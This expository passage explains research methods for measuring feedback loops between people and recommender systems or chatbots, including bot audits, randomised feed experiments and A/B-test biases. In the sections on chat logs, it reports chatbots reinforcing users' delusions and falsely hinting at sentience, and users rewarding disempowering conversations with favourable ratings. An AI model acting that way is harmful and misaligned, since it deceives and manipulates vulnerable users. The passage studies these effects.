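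Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so the researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues do not attribute the rise to new models or any other single cause, and it continued over several months instead of arriving all at once. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different users may have started giving ratings. The share of worrying conversations could also rise because a better model gives users fewer mistakes to complain about. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 50 for worrying conversations and 500 complaints about plain mistakes.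 If a better model halves the mistakes, the same 50 are among 750 ratings, and their share rises from 5% to 6.7% although nobody is using the chatbot differently. A shift towards riskier topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those topics.

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. A developer who trained on such ratings could teach the model to produce more of these conversations. Developers often train with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts by picking the answers it scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The return path from users to the model is plausible, but the study doesn't show it operating. Because the analysis treats each conversation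 separately, it also can't show whether anyone became more dependent from one month to the next.

### Subtracting the recommender's influence

Sometimes researchers have neither a shock nor a release date. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to recover people's own preferences from a single table of undated ratings.

In this model, observed ratings are the sum of people's true preferences and the recommender's contribution. The recommender predicts a person's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films. People accept some of these predictions, and the accepted values enter the next round of predictions. The contributions from successive rounds add up much as the extra minutes of cooking videos do.

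A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into patterns of taste and gives each one a strength. One pattern might be that the same people like several crime dramas. Let s be a pattern's true strength and α a number between 0 and 1 for how readily people accept recommendations. After the ratings are put on a common scale, the model gives:

observed strength = s / (1 − α·s²)

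So α·s² plays the same role as the feedback strength b in the earlier equation. With α = 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.5 appears in the data at 0.67, a third higher, and one with a true strength of 0.8 appears at 2.22, nearly three times as high. Solving the equation for s recovers the true 0.8 from the observed 2.22.

α can't be determined from the table. With α = 0.5, the same observed strength of 2.22 implies a true strength of 1.03, and the estimated amplification drops from 2.8 times to 2.1 times. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all their real datasets because this makes the recommender's effects easiest to see. They also assume that the recommender works by item similarity, that people's average ratings stay about the same, and that α·s² is below 1 for every pattern. The last assumption rules out loops with no resting point without testing for them in the data.

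Tests on real data give the method limited support. It flagged 4% to 5% of ratings as affected in two collections of joke ratings with no recommender, and 27% in ratings from Netflix, which had one. In a music experiment without a recommender, it flagged 15% when listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song. But it also flagged 11% when they couldn't, so a score of that size does not prove there is a loop.

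Across three datasets from the film site MovieLens, the flagged share rose from 28% to 38%, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as influence building up over time. But the datasets also grew from 943 users to about 70,000 and covered many more films. The method may help find items that a recommender has probably promoted, but it can't test whether a loop exists, because the equation assumes one.

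### Who leads whom in a long chat

Chat transcripts seem better suited to studying influence in both directions, because they contain every message in order. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly caused them psychological harm. They used a language model to label the messages with 28 codes. Delusional thinking was labelled in 15.5% of the users' messages, and false claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages.

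Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. They leave open whether romance keeps people talking or whether people who are already absorbed in the chatbot both talk longer and become romantic. Their checks also show why researchers shouldn't rely on automatic labels for rare events. The model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but researchers who read them confirmed only 82.

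*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, estimated how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other. It also used logs from 19 people, with 390,447 messages, each labelled by whether it endorsed a delusion. Its statistical model predicts a message's label from all the earlier messages, whose influence fades with every turn. The researchers fitted one version that let the chatbot's messages influence the user's and one that did not. The first version fitted better, by far more than chance could explain.

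Users had a strong immediate influence on the chatbot, but half of it faded within about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.8 turns, and it was the larger after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had a half-life of 2.5 turns and was the largest on average. In these estimates, surges of delusion tend to start with a user's message and continue because of the chatbot's replies.

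The underlying idea is Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if adding its past to the other's own past improves predictions of the other's future. This is stronger evidence of influence than a simple correlation, but a factor missing from the transcript can still produce the same pattern. Suppose someone hints at a secret discovery, the chatbot spells it out, and the person then declares it true. The chatbot's message helps to predict the declaration even if the person had made up their mind before reading it.

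Some of the apparent influence could also come from how the messages were labelled. The language model was given the three messages before the one it was labelling, so a wild claim by the chatbot might have made the user's reply look more delusional. A decisive test would randomly vary how a chatbot responds to people with delusions, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical.

These logs therefore give some evidence that people and chatbots influenced each other within conversations, among people who had already come to harm. They don't show how often chatbots have this effect, or whether the same people would have developed delusions without using a chatbot.

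### Who holds the data, and who is in it

The size of these studies depended heavily on who ran them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could analyse 1.5 million conversations because two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Two of the three researchers in the Amazon study worked at Microsoft, which made the toolbar. The university teams studying delusions had to find volunteers, and recruited 19. Outsiders can also collect recommendations with automated accounts or use public collections of conversations such as WildChat. Researchers have searched WildChat for signs that users' beliefs become locked in.

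In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal way to get platform data. It covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it too. Researchers who meet the conditions can get data that is already public on the site, such as posts and view counts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

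Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for data that only the platform holds. The Commission's examples include individual histories of what users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of the platform's own experiments, which together are close to what a study of feedback loops needs. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, and a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The platform can also object that it doesn't have the data, so the law is little help if it never saved its past recommendations.

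Researchers can collect donated data without a platform's cooperation, but people who donate may differ greatly from those who don't. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 chatbot users develop delusions. If 10% of them donate their logs, and only 0.1% of the other 9,900 users do, the researcher receives about ten logs from each group. Half the donors have had delusions, compared with 1% of users. Adjusting for age or sex won't correct this, because the decision to donate depends on the outcome under study. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs without signs of delusion. This was reasonable for describing such cases, but it left no comparison group of long, harmless chats.

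Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who know a study is logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently. Asking for old logs avoids this problem, but people then know what is in the logs when they decide whether to share them. If possible, researchers should invite a random sample from a full list of users and ask them a few questions about their use before requesting any logs. They can then report how many people refused and how their answers differed from the donors'.

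## Measuring the machine's response and the person's response separately

Usage records mix the effect of people's behaviour on the system with the effect of the system's outputs on people. Researchers can separate the two by holding one side of the loop fixed. They measure the machine's response by replacing the person with a program whose behaviour they know exactly and recording how the recommendations change. They measure the person's response by randomly changing what real people see while leaving the ranking system unchanged. Multiplying the two responses gives an estimate of the feedback strength. Outsiders can measure both responses without the platform's help, although the platform may interfere.

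### Automated accounts

In an audit with automated accounts (bots, or sock puppets), a program runs the accounts from a script and records what the platform recommends. Bots have no hidden tastes, so if two otherwise identical accounts follow different scripts and get different recommendations, the cause is either the scripts or chance.

For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up 21 new accounts a week, each on its own phone with a simulated location in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, most accounts watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, while a few skipped this stage. For the next six days, every account watched whatever TikTok's "For You" feed offered, up to 1,200 videos. Over 27 weeks, 323 of the 567 runs succeeded, producing more than 280,000 recommendations.

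Political videos became much more common in the feed right after the first day. Their share then declined as the bots kept watching, but it stayed well above that of the accounts with no political history. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell whether these differences came from TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else. Of the 12 Democratic channels used on the first day, 8 belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, so TikTok may have responded to the type of channel as well as to the party.

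Chance differences between accounts can be large. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two accounts did exactly the same things at the same time, the hashtags in their feeds had an average Jaccard similarity of only 10%. A researcher who compared one Democratic bot with one Republican bot would therefore find very different feeds even if politics had no effect on TikTok's recommendations. An audit needs pairs of identical accounts to measure how much feeds differ by chance, and several accounts for each script.

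Reading the feed can also change it, because TikTok plays videos automatically and may count them as watched. To avoid this, the 2026 audit *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* requested the feed from TikTok's servers, read the identifiers of the first ten videos, and ended the session before anything played.

To estimate feedback strength, a researcher needs to know how much the recommendations change for a given change in behaviour. Suppose two bots on the video service have the same history, except that one clicks on 10 more cooking videos. If, averaged over many such pairs, the service then shows that bot 20 more cooking videos than the other, the machine's response is 2 extra displays per extra click.

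### Counterfactual bots

Bots with invented habits may not resemble any real viewer. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave their bots real people's viewing histories. These came from a panel of 87,988 people in the United States whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded. The researchers chose 125 histories of 120 videos each, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare.

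For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. Each bot then watched another 60 videos, chosen by a different rule. The control bot continued with the videos the real person had watched. The second bot always picked the top video in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. Including repeats, there were 1,304 runs.

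On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control bot. The gap was small for viewing histories of centrist news and largest for those with the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence.

This comparison doesn't show how a partisan viewer and the recommender would influence each other over time. A bot that chooses at random watches far-right videos only as often as they appear in the list, but a person who wants them may pick out the few on offer, and the recommender can learn from those picks. The control bot also doesn't show what the person would have watched without the recommender, because past recommendations had already influenced the person's real history.

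Another experiment measured how long the recommender's response lasts. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. After about 30 more videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to change but the sidebar did not. A single product can therefore contain several loops with different speeds.

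The bots got through several months of viewing in two to three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues can't rule out that YouTube would respond differently at normal speed. Bot audits in general measure how a platform adjusts its recommendations to one account's behaviour, but they show little about retraining, because a few hundred accounts hardly change the data of a model that learns from billions of people.

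### Rearranging what people see

To measure the person's response, researchers can alter the page after it leaves the platform. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension called Powermeter to measure how much the order of search results affects clicks. This question was central to the antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

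When someone searched on Google, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random, and then showed the page that way. The control arrangement changed nothing. Three others swapped two of the top three ordinary results. The rest hid shopping boxes, hid shopping boxes and adverts, or hid both and swapped the top two results. The extension never added anything to the page. If someone reloaded the page or repeated a search, they saw the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

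The researchers personally recruited 85 people for the experiment, which ran from September 2023 to January 2024 and collected 56,971 clicks. They dropped clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

In Google's own order, the first result got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved the same result down one place, it got 24%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the relative fall as 42% in their introduction and 44% in their results. Moving the result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On the 3.2% of searches where a shopping box normally appeared, a one-place drop combined with boxes and adverts above the result reduced its clicks by 66%.

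Randomly assigning each search, rather than each person, makes good use of a small group because the same people supply both the treated and the control searches. But it works only if rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how people behave in later ones. If people noticed that the top result had become worse and began to skip it, their behavior in control searches would change too. The researchers therefore kept the changes small, and test users gave no sign of noticing them. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the evidence in the antitrust case, had to end after a week because it made the results noticeably worse.

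In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) studied how people respond to AI-written search summaries. For two weeks, they used a browser extension to hide Google's summaries from a random subset of their 1,065 participants. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. The summaries didn't change the number of searches, so they reduced visits to other websites overall. But the experiment held the supply of web pages fixed. If publishers respond to lost visits by writing less, later summaries will have less to draw on, and a two-week experiment can't measure how large that effect would be.

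### Performative power and its lower bound

Powermeter measures a quantity that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define as a firm's ability to change what people do through its algorithm. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and z_f(u) what they would do if the firm took action f, such as adopting a new ranking. For N people and a set F of possible actions, performative power is:

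P = the largest value, over all f in F, of (1/N) · (sum over u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u))

The researcher chooses the people, the actions, and how to measure distance. In Powermeter, each u is a search instead of a person, and z is 1 if the person clicks the result that Google ranked first and 0 if they don't.

The experiment gives only a lower bound on P because the formula takes the largest effect of any available action, and the researchers tried only a few mild ones. Moving the first result down one place reduced its share of clicks by 0.19, and moving it down two places reduced it by 0.27. So P is at least 0.27 if Google can move the first result down two places.

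The other reason is that opposite changes cancel out in an average but not in P. Suppose that in 100 searches, a swap makes the original first result lose 22 clicks and gain 3 from people who prefer whatever is second. Its share falls by 0.19, but behaviour changes in 25 searches, so P is at least 0.25. An experiment can't observe those 25 changes directly because each search has only one arrangement.

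The bound applies only to the searches of a particular group of people, and it has the usual sampling error. It also bounds only the immediate, one-pass effect. In a dampening loop, the long-run effect is smaller, so it could fall below the bound.

### Multiplying the two responses

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how to combine their result with other data to estimate how much of a site's traffic Google can redirect. Suppose 80% of the visits to a shopping site come from Google, and the site is among the top two results for 70% of those visits. If rearranging the results removes about 53% of the clicks in these positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

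The calculation for a feedback loop is similar, except that the chain of effects returns to where it began. Suppose that in an audit, each extra click on a cooking video leads to 2 extra displays of cooking videos in the next pass, and that in a separate experiment, each extra display leads to 0.04 extra clicks. One extra click then leads to 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 further clicks, so the feedback strength is 0.08. If each extra display led to 0.4 extra clicks instead, the feedback strength would be 0.8.

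The table shows what follows if an improved search page brings in 100 extra clicks every week and the service updates weekly.

| Displays per extra click | Clicks per extra display | Feedback strength | Extra weekly clicks after 1 pass | After 2 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 100 | 108 | 109 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 100 | 180 | 500 |

The recommender responds identically in both rows, so an auditor who measures only the machine can't tell a weak loop from a strong one. Measuring only people's behaviour has the same limitation.

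The product of the two responses is more useful for ruling out a strong loop than for measuring one. If each response could be 10% higher or lower, the long-run gain is between 107 and 111 clicks in the weak loop and between 284 and 3,125 in the strong loop.

Both measurements have to cover the same product, the same kind of user and the same unit of output. Results from the YouTube bots and Powermeter can't be combined to measure one loop, because the first study covers recommended videos and the second covers search results. The clicks per display must also be measured for *extra* displays, not averaged over all displays. Suppose 1,000 displays normally bring 40 clicks, an average of 0.04 per display. If the next 100 displays go to less interested people and bring only one click, the figure to use is 0.01.

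The audit has to run long enough to catch delayed responses, such as those on YouTube's homepage. If one of the two extra displays appears in the first week and the other a few weeks later, a one-week audit misses the second. With 0.4 clicks per display, the researcher would calculate a feedback strength of 0.4 instead of 0.8 and predict a long-run gain of 167 clicks instead of 500.

Averaging across users can also mislead. Suppose half of users make 0.35 clicks per display and half make 0.45, and the recommender responds to each person separately. The average is still 0.4, but the two groups have feedback strengths of 0.7 and 0.9. Their long-run gains are 3.3 and 10 times the initial one, for an average of 6.7, while a calculation from the average click rate gives 5.

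### When the multiplication fails

The product of the two responses describes a small change around present conditions. Over many passes through the loop, the change may grow beyond the range the researcher measured. For example, the first 200 extra displays of cooking videos in a week might yield 0.4 clicks each, and any further displays only 0.1 each because viewers tire of them.

| Extra weekly clicks | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Long run |
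|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant response | 100 | 180 | 244 | 295 | 500 |
| Response weakens after 200 displays | 100 | 180 | 196 | 199 | 200 |

The loops are indistinguishable for two passes. A researcher has to test large changes as well as small ones to detect this kind of saturation.

The machine's response can also depend on the size of the change, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a video platform that temporarily promoted celebrity messages telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them, and that the campaign supplied enough data to change its recommendations.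 If so, an audit that added only a few clicks might have found no response.

People also adapt. Agarwal and Sen's experiment sent all of an additional group's searches to Google's chatbot-style AI Mode. Many people in that group dropped out, and others installed extensions to get around the change. A response measured over the first few days would not have predicted this. Powermeter's small, random swaps show how people react while they still trust the order of the results. If Google put worse results first every day, people might trust the order less, and position would then matter less.

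Meanwhile, the platform keeps changing its system. Mosnar and colleagues repeated audits of TikTok from more than three years earlier. In the original audits, following a creator had the strongest effect on recommendations, but in the new one it was watch time. The similarity between feeds of accounts with the same behaviour had dropped from 35% to 10%. Part of the difference may come from new videos or from changes the researchers had to make to the method. Still, it would be unwise to multiply a machine response from one year by a human response from another.

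Finally, a platform may not treat a bot's clicks like a person's. Mosnar and colleagues requested their bots' data from TikTok and found nearly complete watch histories, but no record of likes and follows for most accounts. Ordinary accounts on TikTok's website had the same gap, so an auditor using the website could wrongly conclude that likes have little effect. TikTok also banned 20 of the bots' accounts during or after the study.

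Researchers have tried to make bots more realistic. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, trained bots on records of real people's behaviour and found that the content the bots received narrowed as they used the platform. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has a language model act out personas drawn from survey data. It compares the same persona under different conditions and relies on the model's biases cancelling out. This works if the model makes the same error in both conditions. But if the model exaggerates a persona's interest in politics, and one feed contains more political videos than the other, the error will be larger for that feed and won't cancel.

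A small trial with volunteers could test whether bots are an adequate substitute for people. The researcher would ask the volunteers to watch ten extra videos on a randomly chosen topic, have bots with similar histories do the same, and compare how much the recommendations change for each group.

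## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Multiplying the machine's response by the person's response works only if the two measurements are compatible. An experiment on a live platform avoids this problem by giving a random group of users a different feed and letting the users and the machine respond at the same time. Technology companies call this an A/B test and use it to decide what to launch.

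During the trial, participants watch, click and follow new accounts, and the recommender adjusts to them, so the feedback loop between each participant and their own feed continues. Almost everything else stays the same. The shared model still learns mainly from people with the old feed, the participants' friends still see the old feed, and creators still make posts that do well in it.

### What a small trial identifies

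Let Y(f, g) be the average outcome for people who get feed f on a platform that has adapted to feed g. A trial on a small share of users estimates

Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)

but the total treatment effect is

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old).

The trial doesn't measure Y(new, new) − Y(new, old), which is how much the outcome under the new feed changes once the whole platform has adapted to it. A company or regulator deciding for everyone needs to know this difference, but someone deciding whether to change the settings on their own account doesn't, because the platform will not adapt to one person.

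Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, argue that small trials usually favour the old system. They work at the games platform Roblox, which launched a new thumbnail format in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found an improvement. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, which few would bother to do for a small test group. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and don't explain how they estimated the later gains, so other changes at the time may account for some of the gains.

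### Switching the algorithm off and on

The best-known feed experiments are those that academics working with Meta ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that replaced some consenting users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. The amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw rose on both platforms, and the amount of uncivil content fell on Facebook. But their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

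The participants had already been using the algorithm when the experiment began, so it tested only what happens when the algorithm is taken away. The results therefore don't show that feed algorithms have no effect on political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, recorded which feed they were using, and paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had started on the algorithmic feed. Some participants were therefore assigned to a different feed from the one they had been using, while the rest kept the same feed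 and served as controls.

The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
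| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. This doesn't prove that the two switches differ, because one estimate can fall just inside the threshold and the other just outside. A better check is to compare the two effects on the study's combined index of political attitudes. Switching on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If the effects were equal and opposite, switching off would have moved it back by 0.12. Instead, switching off moved it 0.02 in the conservative direction, and the reported P value implies a standard error of about 0.02. Allowing for the error in both estimates, the results are nearly three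 standard errors away from being equal and opposite, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be chance.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of it. The algorithm shows posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and it showed more from conservative activists than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on began to follow more of these accounts. If they had then returned to a chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who never switched. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

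For example, suppose someone follows four political activists, and the algorithm leads them to follow two more. They keep following all six after it is switched off. An experiment that begins after they have followed the extra two compares people who follow six activists and have the algorithm with people who follow six and don't. It can't detect the effect of the extra two, because both groups follow them. The chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for a world without the algorithm, and the 2020 result doesn't show that the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no effect on attitudes.

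The finding also limits where the simple equation for cooking videos applies. In that equation, a change disappears over enough passes once its cause is gone. But a list of followed accounts doesn't shrink by itself, so the state of the loop depends on its history as well as its current settings.

The evidence for this explanation has gaps. Participants had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits made little difference, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. The data on followed accounts cover only the 2,387 participants whose accounts the researchers could examine. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. Randomly assigning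 some users of the chronological feed to do so would test directly whether the effects last.

About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the effects of actually using it may be slightly larger than those in the table. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, the dislike between the two sides.

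### Changing one kind of post

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways, so comparing the two can't show which kind of post changes people's feelings. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reranked only posts that express hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Like Powermeter, the study's browser extension altered the page after the platform had sent it. A language model checked each political post on X for eight signs of this hostility, such as distrust of opponents and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four.

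The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports two experiments from a ten-day trial in the summer of 2024. The first three days served as a baseline. One experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed for a random half of its 727 participants. The other, with 529 participants, added flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds. The paper gives the results on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

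| | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both effects are in the expected direction, but their sizes are uncertain. Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had as large a measured effect as a 91% cut. People may react more strongly to seeing more hostile posts than to seeing fewer, or the true effects may differ in size and the trial was too small to show it.

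Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between Americans of different parties. This gives a sense of scale, but doesn't mean that a week with the extension reverses three years of change. Some effects had faded by the final survey, the day after the trial. Cutting exposure lowered people's anger by 5 points out of 100 while they were scrolling, and adding posts raised it by the same amount, but neither difference appeared in that survey.

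This experiment deliberately blocked part of the loop. The extension kept moving hostile posts down the feeds of participants in the reduced-exposure group, whatever X's algorithm learned about them. The results therefore measure how people respond when their exposure is held at a certain level. To find out whether the loop reinforces itself, researchers would also need to know whether people who see more hostile posts engage with them more, which would lead X to show them even more. Rates of liking and resharing rose slightly with more exposure and fell slightly with less, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

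### When both groups train one model

The X experiments had too few participants to change what the platform's shared model learned. A company testing its own algorithm may assign it to a quarter or half of all users, and it usually trains both that algorithm and the one it is compared with on everyone's data. Each algorithm then learns from what the other showed people. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Cong and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

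Suppose the video service's old algorithm often tries out videos that few people have seen. This wastes some viewers' time, but the service discovers which of these videos people like. A new algorithm recommends only videos that people are already known to like. In an A/B test where both algorithms learn from the same data, the new algorithm benefits from the old one's discoveries without wasting its own viewers' time. Once the new algorithm replaces the old one, the service stops making these discoveries.

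Brennan and colleagues describe this with a model of a system that has already settled into equilibrium. Leaving out the size of the catalogue, the outcome for person i is:

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + sum over other people j of wᵢⱼ · γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the algorithm that person i gets, and β(zᵢ) is its direct benefit. The weight wᵢⱼ is how much person j's data inform the recommendations for person i, so it is large for people with similar tastes. The learning benefit γ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is how much person i's algorithm gains from data that person j's algorithm produced.

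In this example, the outcome is hours of viewing a day, and each person's weights add up to 1. The direct benefit is 1 hour for the old algorithm and 1.05 hours for the new one. Data produced under the old algorithm add 0.3 hours, whichever algorithm uses them, and data produced under the new one add 0.1 hours.

If everyone has the old algorithm, people watch 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 hours. If everyone has the new one, they watch 1.05 + 0.1 = 1.15 hours. The total treatment effect is −0.15 hours, so the service shouldn't launch the new algorithm.

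In an ordinary A/B test with half the users in each group, both algorithms learn from an even mixture of data, which adds 0.2 hours of viewing in each group. The new group watches 1.25 hours and the old group 1.20. Because the test shows a gain of 0.05 hours, the company launches the new algorithm, which then reduces viewing by 0.15 hours. A larger test would not correct this error and would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

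| Design | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same algorithm | 1.15 | 1.30 | −0.15 |
| Ordinary A/B test | 1.25 | 1.20 | +0.05 |
| Separate training data | 1.10 | 1.15 | −0.05 |
| Clusters with 10% leakage | 1.16 | 1.29 | −0.13 |

The example assumes that data from either algorithm are equally useful to both. If each algorithm could learn only from its own data, sharing would make no difference, and the ordinary test would also give −0.05.

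### Designs that keep the groups apart

With separate training data, each algorithm learns only from its own group, so neither benefits from the other's data. But each has half as much data as it would have after a launch. The learning benefits fall from 0.3 to 0.15 for one algorithm and from 0.1 to 0.05 for the other, so the test gives the right direction but only a third of the true effect.

Unequal groups make this worse. If 5% of users get the new algorithm, it learns from 5% of the data while the old one learns from 95%. In the model, the difference becomes −0.23, which exaggerates the loss. The company could instead compare two groups of 5%, each with its own data, and leave the other 90% out of the analysis. Both algorithms then have the same amount of data, but too little to learn much. The difference becomes +0.04, which is close to the direct benefit alone and has the wrong sign.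 The groups therefore need to be large as well as equal.

With clustering, the company groups people with similar tastes and assigns each whole cluster to one algorithm. Each algorithm then learns mostly from its own users, and the company doesn't have to discard any data. The 10% leakage in the table means that a tenth of the total weight links people in different clusters. By chance, half of those links join people with the same algorithm. The new algorithm therefore gets 95% of its learning from its own data and 5% from the old algorithm's. This learning is worth 0.11 in total, compared with 0.29 for the old algorithm's.

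The bias from clustering in this example is 0.2 times the leakage. At 50% leakage, clustering does no better than separate data, and above 75% its estimate has the wrong sign. Clustering also makes the estimate less precise, because a company that assigns 50 countries has 50 units to compare instead of millions. Brennan and colleagues estimate that the error grows by roughly the square root of the number of users per cluster, so with 10,000 users per cluster it would be about 100 times as large. The increase is smaller if people in the same cluster behave very differently. They suggest measuring the error beforehand with an A/A test, in which both groups have the same algorithm.

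A third design separates both users and items, so each half of the users sees a different half of the videos. This keeps the amount of data per video about the same. If 1,000 people each watch 20 of 1,000 videos, the average video gets 20 views, and it also gets 20 if 500 people each watch 20 of 500 videos. If each algorithm learned only from its own half of the users but could show all 1,000 videos, it would have only 10 views per video to learn from.

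However, every user will have the full catalogue after the launch. In the equilibrium model, this design has the same learning bias as separate data, plus another bias if one algorithm depends more on a large catalogue. Suppose the full catalogue contributes 0.2 hours of viewing under the new algorithm and 0.1 under the old one. The total treatment effect is then −0.05 and the design's estimate is 0, so its bias is 0.05, compared with 0.10 for separate data. If the two catalogue values are swapped, the bias rises to 0.15. A company could correct for the catalogue bias by measuring how viewing changes as it shrinks the catalogue, but it would have to assume that the pattern continues up to full size.

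Switching everyone between the two algorithms, for example in alternate weeks, separates the two conditions in time. But this week's model is still trained partly on last week's data, and people may buy something this week because they saw it recommended last week. This makes the method a poor fit for slow feedback loops.

### How well the designs work

Brennan and colleagues tested the first three designs by simulating 100 users, 1,000 items and 100 periods, with ten new items in each period. They measured how often users chose to consume an item. They compared four recommenders: one that knew everyone's tastes, one that recommended at random, and two that learned from users' choices.

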